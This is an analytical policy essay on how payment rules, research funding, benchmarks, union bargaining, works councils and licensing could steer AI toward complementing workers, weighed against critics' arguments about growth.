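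The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) wants to change this by paying for results. Under its November 2026 roadmap, CMS would start with lower-risk uses of AI and allow more autonomy if the evidence supports it. CMS already pays digital health companies for patients' outcomes in ACCESS, a ten-year pilot that began in July 2026. In September it extended the pilot to more chronic conditions (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*).

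Paying for results lets companies choose the cheapest way to achieve them, which may not involve many people. In this illustration, with invented numbers, an insurer pays a company for each patient whose blood pressure comes under control:

| | Nurse with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | $120 | $30 |
| Patients who reach the target | 70 percent | 50 percent |
| Profit per patient if success pays $300 | $90 | $120 |
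| Profit per patient if success pays $600 | $300 | $270 |

If the payment is $300, the company does without the nurse, even though fewer patients get better. It keeps the nurse only if the payment is above $450. Participants in the PHTI workshop wanted rates to start high and fall as AI gets cheaper, which in this example would eventually eliminate the nurse's job. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* states that organizations in ACCESS must have a physician as clinical director, but this requirement alone does not determine how many clinicians treat patients.

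A public insurer might still prefer AI alone. Fewer than one in four US adults with high blood pressure have it under control, and software that needs little supervision could reach many who now get no help. To support nurses as well, Medicare has to pay for something they add, such as better results for difficult patients, or make their involvement a condition of payment. Otherwise it may be buying very good health care, but it isn't steering AI toward workers.

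CMS is also creating a way to pay for diagnostic software itself. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* describes the July 2026 proposal, which covers programs that produce a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation. Bettelheim reports that Medicare recognized such software as a medical service in November but has not yet settled what some of it is worth. Such a payment encourages developers to make diagnostic tools, whether they extend what a nurse can do or take over some of the nurse's work.

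Schools are harder to influence from Washington, because about 13,000 local districts do most of the buying. The federal E-Rate program has subsidized their internet connections since the 1990s, and by 2021, 95 percent of public school classrooms had Wi-Fi. But tools that help teachers teach are harder to specify than internet connections, and districts' needs for them vary more. States could negotiate shared contracts that require developers to test their products with teachers, and a large state might be a big enough customer to change a product's design.

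### Who would write the requirements?

Officials used to buying equipment such as wheelchairs may not know what to ask of an AI company. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose an AI division within the federal government to advise the many agencies that fund, buy or regulate AI, in areas from transportation to the military. For health care and education, government experts would work with hospitals, schools, patients, parents and professional groups to decide what the tools should achieve, but they wouldn't build the tools or dictate how anyone uses them.

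For example, the division might help Medicare ask whether a developer has tested its diagnostic software with nurses as well as specialists. But an agency could ignore the advice, and AI companies can pay experts far more than the government does. Such a unit is also easy to close. The General Services Administration set up 18F, a consultancy that helped federal agencies build and buy software, in 2014 and closed it in 2025. A hospital supplier planning a product that takes five years to develop might reasonably wonder whether the officials who requested it will still be there when it is finished.

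### Can $3 billion a year make a difference?

The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024. Private investors put about $109 billion into US AI companies in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. That is roughly 36 times the annual federal spending. The gap has grown since then. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $600 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI data centers.

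Three billion dollars is not enough to change the direction of the most advanced models, though Acemoglu and colleagues consider it "surely enough money to move the needle." Those models require enormous computing power, and most of the people who can build them work for companies. Industry hired nearly 70 percent of new US AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

But developers can build a tool for nurses or electricians by adapting an existing frontier model instead of training a new one. The expensive parts are then collecting data from the trade, designing the tool and testing it with workers. For example, a tenth of the federal budget would pay for 60 such projects a year at $5 million each. Grants could also support research on why some combinations of people and AI work better than others. Companies have less reason to pay for this research, since competitors can use the results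 too.

Some of the $3 billion already pays for research on defense, medicine and basic science, so redirecting it would take money from that work. A grant also ends before anyone knows whether customers want the product, as happened with Scandinavia's typesetting project. Aghion and his coauthors found that research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean car patents. Grants are therefore more promising if a public hospital or school system has already agreed to buy a tool that passes its tests.

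Acemoglu and his coauthors would rather have developers compete than have the government choose one and tell it what to make. They suggest prizes like those of DARPA, the US military's research agency. China has encouraged fierce competition among firms in favored industries, but most of the companies it subsidizes eventually fail, and the economists doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States. Prizes partly avoid this problem because only the winner gets paid.

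DARPA's best-known prize shows that prizes can spur a new technology, but also that the choice of goal matters. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert, and no entrant got farther than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The leader of the winning team then started Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. The prize worked, but because DARPA had asked for vehicles without drivers, the resulting technology replaces drivers. A prize for tools that help workers would need a way to score how well a person and a machine perform together.

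### Scoring people and AI together

AI researchers have proposed something similar for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how well a person and an AI do a task together, how smoothly they work together, and how the work affects the person, including whether the person learns, feels in control and knows when to trust the AI.

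Some experiments suggest that these tests would favor different systems from today's. In research that Kulveit and colleagues cite, improving an AI system's own accuracy sometimes made the human-AI team perform worse, because people could no longer predict when the system would be wrong. In the cooperative video game Overcooked, AI players trained to cooperate with people scored much higher with human partners than AI players trained only with copies of themselves. The role of the AI matters too. When language models commented on people's writing, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality, but experts did worse when a model wrote the first draft.

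Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose testing in three stages. Developers would screen models with ordinary benchmarks, then use simulated people to improve the design, and then test with real people before release. They acknowledge that simulated users may not reproduce the fatigue, bias and variety of real ones, and they would not let simulations replace the final stage.

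A high team score may still say little about whether employers need the person. Suppose, as an illustration, that a person working alone scores 60 on some task:

| | AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over person alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 85 | 25 | 5 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 30 | 0 |

Model B has the higher team score and improves the person's result more, but the person adds nothing to its work. A developer who built for this benchmark could make the same automation software as before. A test meant to steer AI toward workers should therefore also report how much the person adds to the AI's work. Even that measure would not predict employment, because one person with an excellent tool might do the work of three.

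Benchmarks that measure how well people and AI work together are a cheap way to influence developers, who care a lot about rankings. A government could pay for the tests with real people and require results from any company that wants to sell to it. But if customers keep choosing software that works alone, developers may think these benchmarks matter only to researchers.

### Would more competition help?

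Acemoglu and colleagues blame the dominant technology companies for drawing start-ups toward automation and data-driven advertising, since many start-ups sell to these companies or hope one will acquire them. They therefore want regulators to review mergers more strictly and to stop large companies from pricing below cost to drive out rivals. Founders might then have more freedom to build tools for nurses or electricians.

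More competition could also speed up automation. Suppose an AI service costs $10 an hour to provide and replaces a worker. A company without competitors might charge $24, and then only employers who pay more than $24 an hour would want it. If competition pushed the price down to $12, employers who pay $15 would want it too, and more workers would lose their jobs. But the automation would be less likely to be so-so, because an employer replacing a worker who earns $30 an hour would save $18 an hour instead of $6.

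New companies also have the same reason as old ones to help employers cut payroll. The three economists cite no case in which antitrust enforcement turned a technology toward workers. Enforcement has a better chance of preventing AI companies from keeping all the gains from helpful tools. In the clinic example, a higher software fee took away almost everything the nurses had gained, and competing suppliers would find it harder to charge that much. This is a good reason for antitrust enforcement, but enforcement mostly affects who benefits from AI tools and has much less effect on which ones developers build.

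### Norms and voluntary promises

Developers also respond to what their peers admire. In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, Klinova shares Brynjolfsson's concern that researchers who try to match human abilities end up replacing workers. Klinova led work on this subject at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016.

Companies often say their products augment workers, but any company can make that claim, and even makers of surveillance software present it as help for employees. Klinova therefore wants companies to disclose how their systems affect labor demand and job quality. The disclosures would include independent surveys of the workers who use a system, and would explain what say those workers had in how it was introduced and how they can challenge its decisions. A company that really helps workers could then prove it to customers.

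In 2023 the Partnership on AI published voluntary guidelines that include a list of recommended practices and a tool for assessing a system's likely effects on jobs. A developer that follows the guidelines may spot a problem early enough to change the design, but one that expects bad results can skip the assessment or keep it private. Governments could make disclosure more useful by requiring their own suppliers to disclose their assessments. Even then, developers may be unable to estimate effects on jobs outside the workplaces they study.

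The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, has accepted papers on this subject, including Kulveit's in 2026. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025), accepted a year earlier, argues that safety researchers should treat the loss of meaningful work as a safety problem. Changing what researchers get hired and promoted for would take much more than publishing such arguments.

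Private funders have since committed some money. In July 2025, the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders promised $1 billion over 15 years through NextLadder Ventures, partly for AI tools that help social workers, public defenders and others who assist people in difficulty. In October 2025, ten foundations started Humanity AI with $500 million over five years, and work is one of its five subjects. Acemoglu and his coauthors are working with small technology companies and nonprofits to develop an AI aid for teachers, which they plan to test first in a large Indian state.

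AI companies have promised more for training and research than for new kinds of tools. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million in 2025 to an academy where the American Federation of Teachers trains teachers to use AI. Anthropic also began offering grants of up to $50,000 for research on AI's economic effects. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised that AI would complement Americans' work, but the plan's measures for workers were mainly training, retraining and better data.

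Funding from NextLadder and Humanity AI comes to about $167 million a year, and only part of that will pay for tools that help workers. In June 2026, one company, Cadence, announced that it had raised $100 million to automate chronic care. Its system now supports a remote team that adjusts patients' medication, and how Medicare pays for that care will help determine how many people stay on the team.

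## How could workers influence the AI that employers use?

Some call centers use software that listens to each conversation, suggests what the agent should say next, and tracks the agent's tone for managers. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) cites this software as an example of workplace monitoring, but a new agent might welcome the suggestions. Whether the software works mainly as a coach or as a supervisor depends on choices the employer makes after buying it. Empowerment Companion and Amazon's Flex app differ in much the same way. Grants and benchmarks for developers have little effect on employers' choices, so workers need another way to influence them.

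There is also an economic argument for giving workers a say. A union that could bargain over machines as well as pay might accept a lower wage to keep out a mediocre machine. This would avoid the waste that can result when workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

### What the Hollywood writers won

When the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike in May 2023, its members expected studios to generate first drafts with AI and then hire people only to revise them, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). This worried them because studios pay much less for revising a script than for writing one.

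The contract that ended the strike deals with this through pay. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a writer who receives an unpublished AI draft counts as the first writer of the screenplay. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite (invented fees). Without this clause, the studio could save $60,000 by supplying an AI draft and paying the writer only for a rewrite. The clause makes the studio pay $100,000 either way, so it has a reason to supply an AI draft only if the draft improves the script or saves time.

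Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to, and it must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. The studios also agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year to discuss the technology. None of these clauses guarantees that a studio will hire a certain number of writers. Staffing rules do more to guarantee jobs, and the 2026 contract requires more shows to keep two writers employed during production.

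The 2026 contract, which 90 percent of voting members approved (WGA, 2026), added little on AI. It keeps the 2023 terms and requires studios to notify the Guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, but the WGA summary mentions no right to block the deal or receive a share. Fortune (2023) had pointed out that the earlier contract didn't stop studios from training AI on scripts they own. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes licensing scripts as only slightly more onerous now. The new contract runs until May 2030.

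Other Hollywood unions went further on some points. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, describes a bargaining process that starts when a producer wants to use a synthetic performer in a role a person would otherwise play. Directors won a training program that employers pay for.

Hollywood is a favorable case for unions. One contract covers the major studios, so none can undercut the others by refusing its terms. A writers' strike can also stop much of the industry's production.

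### How many workers have such protection?

Nearly 90 percent of US workers have no union, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. Its members at Politico took management to arbitration over AI tools, and in 2025 the arbitrator ruled that the company had broken its promises of advance notice and human oversight. An AI clause can therefore be enforced, though the ruling came more than a year after some of the tools appeared.

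Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 US union members in January and February 2025 with the polling company YouGov. The questions were about software that monitors workers or uses data about them to make decisions, so the results don't show how many contracts limit employers' ability to replace people with AI.

| What union members said about their contract | Share |
|---|---|
| It has at least one clause on these tools | 38% |
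| Employer must notify workers before introducing them | 23% |
| Employer must explain how it will use the data | 18% |
| Workers may correct the data | 12% |
| Don't know | 42% |

About 20 percent said their contract had no such clause. Because so many didn't know, the true coverage could be well above 38 percent, though some who reported a clause may have been wrong. Among members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier, 51 percent reported a clause, compared with 36 percent of those whose contracts dated from 2024 or 2025. This is puzzling, because unions seem unlikely to have become less interested in the subject.

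Only 38 percent agreed that they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology, and 34 percent disagreed. Members who reported a clause were more likely to say they had input, but an assertive union might produce both the clause and the input. Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause. The industries with the most clauses were not the ones where monitoring is most common.

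Laws on surveillance can protect people who have no union. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The United States has no federal equivalent. According to the Center for American Progress, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, argued in a 2022 memo that many of the AI tools employers use were already illegal. Her successor withdrew the memo in 2025. California requires large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and bans quotas that keep them from taking breaks.

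Surveillance rules could slightly influence which AI employers choose. If a company can't use call recordings to discipline its call-center agents, software that mainly monitors them is less useful to it, and software that mainly coaches them becomes more attractive. But the rules don't discourage the company from replacing the agents altogether.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

A company that accepts limits on AI may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two call-center companies bid for the same work. The first has promised its union not to replace agents with software, and the second has used software to cut its costs by 15 percent. The first may lose the contract, and its agents may then lose the jobs the promise was meant to protect.

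In sectoral bargaining, one or more unions negotiate with many employers, and the agreement applies to every workplace in an industry or region. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* notes that US labor law has not traditionally included it. American unions mostly organize one workplace or company at a time, which gives each employer a reason to resist. Harvard Magazine's *A Gut Renovation for U.S. Labor Law* (2020) describes a plan from Harvard's Clean Slate project that would start sectoral bargaining once 5,000 workers, or 10 percent of those in an industry, belonged to a worker organization.

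Two proposals from November 2026 apply these ideas to AI. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to unions, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US union federation. The paper recommends passing the PRO Act, which would fine employers that retaliate against organizers and make it easier to reach a first contract. The House of Representatives passed versions of the act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. In June 2026 the House passed a narrower bill to speed up first contracts, according to OnLabor, a labor law blog.

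An earlier brief, the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also proposed that Congress clarify when employers must bargain over AI. Employers already have to negotiate pay and working conditions, but they can make some basic business decisions alone and negotiate only the effects. Lawyers disagree about which of these rules applies to automation. A union that can negotiate only effects, such as severance pay, has no influence over which AI tool the company buys.

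Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, by Patrick Oakford, focuses on the states. Federal labor law overrides, or preempts, most state laws on private-sector bargaining. Oakford wants Congress to lift this preemption for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies, so that states could create their own systems. In July 2026 a federal judge struck down, on preemption grounds, a New York law that let a state board oversee private-sector unions unless the federal board successfully asserted jurisdiction (OnLabor 2026).

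Massachusetts voters gave rideshare drivers the right to unionize in 2024. Preemption didn't apply because the drivers count as independent contractors, whom federal labor law doesn't cover. Block and Sachs (2026), in *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement*, report that 70,000 workers in the state won a new union in spring 2026.

Oakford's other proposal is industry standard boards, public bodies that set minimum conditions for every employer in an industry. California already has one for fast food, which can raise the industry's minimum wage. PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* suggests that such boards could also oversee the use of technology. For example, a board could require human review before software dismisses anyone, or advance notice of new monitoring. It could do this even in industries with few union members, which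 is a considerable advantage because the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges organizing in the sectors where exposure to AI is highest and union membership lowest.

Employers' lawyers object to these boards. MacDonald (2026), whose firm represents management, treats state industry councils as one of several union-backed policies that erode the federal system of bargaining. The boards would also face a practical problem with AI. A $20 pay floor means the same thing in every restaurant, but a rule written for today's AI tools may make little sense in two years. Established companies and unions would also have the most influence over the rule, while a start-up with a better way to use the technology would probably have no seat on the board.

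### What happens when workers have a say?

The best evidence comes from Europe, where many companies must consult employees about new technology. In German workplaces with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council. Managers need its consent to introduce technology that can monitor employees, and the council can call in an AI expert at the company's expense. Works councils can't call strikes, and they usually leave pay to unions, which often negotiate for a whole industry.

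Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, linked a survey of German plants that recorded robot adoption between 2015 and 2018 to their workers' employment records. They compared what happened to workers when plants with and without works councils adopted robots. Plants with councils adopted robots just as often. But according to Böckler Impuls (2025), a larger share of their robots were big, highly productive machines. The share of employees in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher in plants with councils, and the gap widened temporarily to 14.5 points when robots arrived.

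Workers in plants with a council were less likely to lose their jobs. ZEW's *Technologisation* reports that pay for production workers in easily automated occupations fell by about 3.5 percent in plants without a council, while councils prevented this loss. Older workers benefited most. Productivity also grew faster after automation in plants with councils, so the protection doesn't seem to have reduced efficiency. It did cost some employees money, since Findeisen and colleagues found smaller earnings gains for people outside production.

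These results fit the idea that workers can push companies away from so-so automation. A council that can't block a robot still has good reason to ask for one that works well and for training to use it. But employees decide whether to form a council, so plants with one may differ in other ways, such as having better management. The study is also about robots in factories. An office can change its AI software every few months, which gives a council less time to respond.

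In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation used more robots and other advanced technology. To check whether representation was the cause, they compared workplaces just above and just below the size at which workers gain stronger legal rights to representation, since these should otherwise be similar. They concluded that representation doesn't seem to discourage new technology and may encourage practices that help people work with it.

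*Contested Transparency* (2023), which covers more than 21,000 European workplaces, found that employee representation increased the use of digital monitoring. The study doesn't settle why. Workers may accept monitoring more readily when representatives they elected can limit how managers use the data, or a council may make monitoring easier to introduce without making it much better.

Some advocates also want workers on company boards. Roosevelt Forward's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* combines this with sectoral bargaining, and the British think tank IPPR combines it with a legal duty to disclose the use of AI and consult staff about it. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used a German reform to test the effect of board seats. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while small ones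 founded later did not. Companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and machines and outsourced less, but they didn't pay higher wages, and a larger share of their income went to capital. So board seats gave workers little protection against a falling labor share, at least when workers held only a minority of votes.

### Who owns what a worker knows?

AI tools often learn from records of people at work. For example, the call-center assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied used past conversations to learn which replies the best agents gave, but those agents hardly benefited from it. Acemoglu and colleagues want intellectual property protection for workers' expertise to discourage what they call "expertise theft".

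Current US law gives employees little control. The employer normally owns the copyright in whatever employees write for their jobs, and copyright doesn't protect a method of working. Trade secret law mostly protects companies. California lets employees of larger businesses see and correct the personal data their employer holds, but this doesn't entitle them to payment when the employer uses the data to train a machine. Experienced employees can take their skills to another job, but the company keeps the machine trained on their work.

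One possible remedy is to give workers a right to refuse the use of their records to train AI, but a few people could then block a tool that would help many others. Suppose a hospital needs the records of 500 nurses to train an assistant, and each nurse independently has a 99.5 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all 500 agree is about 8 percent (0.995^500). The hospital could often leave out those who refuse, but the data may then be less reliable, especially for rare conditions that only a few nurses have seen.

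A right to payment would cause fewer problems. Radio stations buy a license from an organization that distributes the money to songwriters, instead of negotiating with each one, and unions could do something similar for work records. Payment could also improve the tools. Workers who expect software to replace them have good reason to keep their best techniques to themselves, but earning a share would give them a reason to explain them. Useful tools for electricians and nurses depend on this kind of knowledge.

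But a charge on all uses of the data wouldn't steer AI toward workers, because the same repair records can train an assistant for mechanics or a system that makes their training unnecessary. To favor the assistant, the law would have to charge more for tools that replace the people who supplied the data, and somebody would have to decide which tools do. Developers might also buy records from countries without such a right. And paying today's experts wouldn't help people who would have learned the trade later.

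### Letting nurses and paralegals do more

Professional licenses already give some workers a lot of control over technology. If only a doctor may prescribe a drug, a nurse practitioner with excellent diagnostic software still needs a doctor to sign the prescription. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore want to loosen licensing rules so that AI can help less credentialed workers do more valuable work.

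In a 2016 study, Morris Kleiner and colleagues compared US states with different rules for nurse practitioners. Where only physicians could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners worked fewer hours for lower wages, physicians earned more, and a child's routine checkup cost 3 to 16 percent more. They found no sign that looser rules increased infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Loosening the rules seems to help nurse practitioners and patients but lower physicians' earnings, and one would expect similar effects from a technology that lets less-trained workers do more expert work.

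The rules sometimes protect patients. In a study of emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that nurse practitioners used more resources than physicians and had worse results on average, particularly with complicated patients. AI might narrow this gap, but a state would want evidence before changing the law. The state could begin with simple cases, where the gap is smaller.

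Law has a similar division between lawyers and paraprofessionals. Since 2021, Arizona has licensed legal paraprofessionals to represent clients in some family, civil and criminal cases without a lawyer's supervision. With good AI tools, they might handle harder cases at prices more people can afford, but lawyers who rely on simple divorces for their income would lose work.

Loosening licensing rules can also open work to AI instead of to nurse practitioners. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor's involvement. This may be better for patients than waiting for a doctor or nurse practitioner. A state that wants to help nurse practitioners has to let them do the work while still requiring that a person do it, and that requirement becomes harder to defend as the software improves.

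### Whom does worker power leave out?

Giving workers more bargaining power may encourage the automation they want to prevent. If they use it to raise their pay further above what they could earn elsewhere, more machines become worth buying. This is a serious objection because there is evidence that expensive low-skilled labor increases patents on automation.

The German evidence doesn't refute this argument, because works councils seldom bargain over pay. They influence technology without greatly raising labor costs at the plant. An American union usually bargains over both pay and technology at a single company, which can escape the higher pay and the rules by automating or by moving the work somewhere without a union. This is a reason to separate the two, for instance by having a council or standards board deal with technology while pay is settled across the industry. It is also a reason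 for unions to bargain over which machines a company buys before it decides.

A harder problem is that unions answer to their current members. In 1960, longshoremen on the US West Coast agreed to let employers mechanize cargo handling. In return, employers paid about $29 million into a fund that protected registered longshoremen from layoffs and helped them retire early. The deal benefited those men and the companies that shipped goods, but it did nothing to preserve jobs for later workers.

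German factories show the same pattern on a larger scale. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that robots displaced jobs in manufacturing, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. Existing employees became more likely to stay with their employers, often in new tasks at the same plant. Companies adjusted partly by not hiring young people entering the labor force, who bore most of the burden.

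AI may repeat this, since the sharpest employment declines in ADP's payroll data were among workers aged 22 to 25. A no-layoff promise could make it worse, because a company that can't lay off staff may stop hiring instead. Unions could ask for a minimum number of trainee positions, and states could give young jobseekers and consumers a seat on standards boards. Existing union members would then have to give up something for people who don't pay dues, and asking them to do that has rarely helped union leaders win elections.

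## Would government steering do more harm than good?

A no-layoff deal can protect a union's members while leaving fewer openings for everyone else. Critics think steering AI would have the same effect across a whole economy. They argue that governments would protect the jobs and skills people already have, and that the resulting slower growth would leave later generations poorer than they would otherwise be. Critics also doubt that officials know enough to steer AI or could resist corporate lobbying, and they warn that other countries will automate anyway.

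### Does replacing workers make workers richer?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, made the growth argument in August 2026. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* holds that much of the rise in living standards has come from doing old tasks with less labor. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can do different work, and the country produces more. ITIF objects that the pro-worker paper's standard would have ruled out building tractors.

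The complaint about tractors is unfair. Acemoglu and colleagues write that a technology can fail their definition and still be good for society, and they don't propose banning any. But a lot of history supports the rest of the argument. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* puts real income per US worker at about 25 times its level in the late 18th century, when nearly everyone farmed, and labor's share of national income at about two-thirds. Other measures put the share lower, but the difference is small compared with this growth. If the labor share had fallen from two-thirds to one-half over the same period, average pay would still have risen almost 19-fold.

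But workers may wait a long time for their share of the growth. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Wages then grew faster than output for the rest of the century, but many of the first mill workers had died by then.

It is also hard to say how much of the growth depended on replacing people, because many new tasks appeared in the same two centuries. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that the examples in *Power and Progress* don't show technologists inventing the wrong things and hurting workers. Even if Smith is right, we still don't know whether a different mix of inventions would have produced more growth or less.

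ITIF adds that many jobs aren't worth saving. It cites a University of Chicago analysis that found low job satisfaction among cashiers, hand packers, laborers and customer service representatives, and it wants machines to do more of this work. That is reasonable if the workers move on to something better, but people usually take the best job they can get, so an unhappy packer who loses the job may end up in a worse one. Automation can also disappoint. ITIF praises Japan's Henn-na hotels for using robots as staff, but in 2019 the first of these hotels retired more than half of its 243 robots, some of which had made extra work for the humans.

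### What happens to people who lose their jobs

According to ITIF, the pro-worker paper treats a layoff as the end of a worker's career. ITIF cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on people who had lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About 66 percent had found new work, and the share was 74.5 percent among those aged 25 to 54. Most of those back in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. These figures cover layoffs of every kind, including those caused by weak sales or a company closing.

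Reemployment figures for displaced workers are less encouraging than they sound. Suppose that 66 out of 100 displaced workers find new jobs, that 55 of those jobs are full-time, and that 60 percent of the 55 pay at least as much as the old job. Only the 66 is a real figure, but under these assumptions just 33 of the 100 are back in full-time work at their old pay or better. Some of the others will have retired by choice. But even workers who match their old pay haven't fully recovered if they would have had raises by now.

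Studies that compare displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs find large and lasting losses in earnings. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling companies earned about 25 percent less per year in the long run. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that US men who lost stable jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

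Automation often hurts workers less than a mass layoff does. James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues studied Dutch companies that spent heavily on automation between 2000 and 2016. Over five years, their existing employees lost an average of about 9 percent of one year's earnings, mostly because some of them left and spent time out of work. Older and longer-serving employees lost more, and benefits replaced only part of the loss.

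ITIF compares displacement to the soreness people feel after lifting weights. It is right that few displaced workers stay out of work for good, and the Dutch losses are modest on average. But people who lift weights get stronger themselves, while a 58-year-old who loses a well-paid job may bear most of the harm from a change that mainly benefits customers, shareholders and people still at school. That is a good reason to help the 58-year-old, but whether it is also a reason to change the technology depends on how much growth would be lost.

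### How much growth is a higher labor share worth?

Suppose steering would immediately raise the labor share from 0.55 to 0.58 but cut economic growth from 2.0 to 1.8 percent a year. The table compares incomes with and without steering. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Years after steering begins | Total income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 5.5% higher |
| 10 | 1.9% lower | 3.4% higher |
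| 20 | 3.8% lower | 1.4% higher |
| 30 | 5.7% lower | 0.6% lower |

Workers as a group fall behind after about 27 years. Their total earnings from the start, counted without interest, stay ahead for about 47 years. Most people working today would therefore gain from this policy, and their grandchildren would lose.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change in growth | Rise in labor share | Workers fall behind after |
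|---|---|---|
| −0.1 points | 3 points | 54 years |
| −0.2 points | 3 points | 27 years |
| −0.5 points | 3 points | 11 years |
| −0.2 points | 0.8 points | 7 years |

A 3-point rise in the labor share is optimistic. In simulations by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, tax reforms raised it by only 0.8 to 2.5 points.

It also matters whether steering lowers growth permanently or reduces income only once. If total income fell by 3.8 percent and growth then returned to 2.0 percent, workers would stay 1.4 percent ahead forever. Korinek and Stiglitz's model of automation has a one-time loss, about 0.5 percent of output in the example worked out earlier. To make their strongest case, critics have to show that steering would keep slowing innovation year after year. ITIF asserts that the pro-worker agenda would be a disaster but doesn't estimate how much it would reduce growth.

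Proponents reply that steering need not reduce growth. They want to move effort away from so-so automation, which displaces workers for little gain in productivity. If so-so automation takes up a fifth of developers' effort but contributes only 0.2 percentage points of the 2.0 percent growth, the other four-fifths contribute 1.8 points, or 0.45 points for each fifth.

- If the redirected effort does as well as the rest, growth rises to 2.25 percent.
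- If it does as well as so-so automation did, growth stays at 2.0 percent and workers get a larger share.
- If it produces tools nobody wants, growth falls to 1.8 percent, as in the first table.

The reply therefore works only if so-so automation is a weak use of effort and something better is available. Some evidence supports the first condition. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that lost worker rents offset most of automation's productivity gains, though they had to assume the cost saving. There is much less evidence for the second, because few tools that create new work for people have been carefully evaluated.

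The growth objection is strongest against measures that make all AI more expensive, such as a tax on every token. It is much weaker against a lower payroll tax, or a tax that stops only automation that barely pays for itself.

### Losing inventions nobody has thought of

Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, told the *New York Times* in 1964 that the laser was "a solution seeking a problem." EIG uses the story to argue that even if officials could predict what a tool would do to jobs and tell that it was so-so, they would not know which later inventions would depend on it. Automatic telephone switches eliminated many operators' jobs, but they also led to the digital switches behind modern telecommunications.

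A serious problem with taxing so-so automation is that new technologies are often so-so at first. Suppose the first version of a machine would cut an employer's costs by 5 percent and the fifth would cut them by 50 percent. An automation tax of 10 percent would make the first version unprofitable, so the manufacturer might never get the money or experience it needs to build the fifth. Automated customer service, which Acemoglu and Restrepo considered so-so in 2019, has since become much better at answering questions.

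The same thing can happen to helpful tools, though. If companies neglect an assistant for nurses because its first version is clumsy, the better versions never arrive, and nobody will know what they would have led to. Unknown future inventions are a reason to keep many lines of research open, and a market in which most developers follow one approach doesn't do that. EIG's example also assumes that the government would have stopped automatic switching, whereas most steering proposals would have raised its price a little or paid for research on something else.

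The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) worries that officials would design technology around existing jobs. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) points out that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so US banks opened more branches and gave tellers more customer service work. Spreadsheets similarly led to new careers in financial analysis. It would have been a mistake for the government to protect tellers from cash machines.

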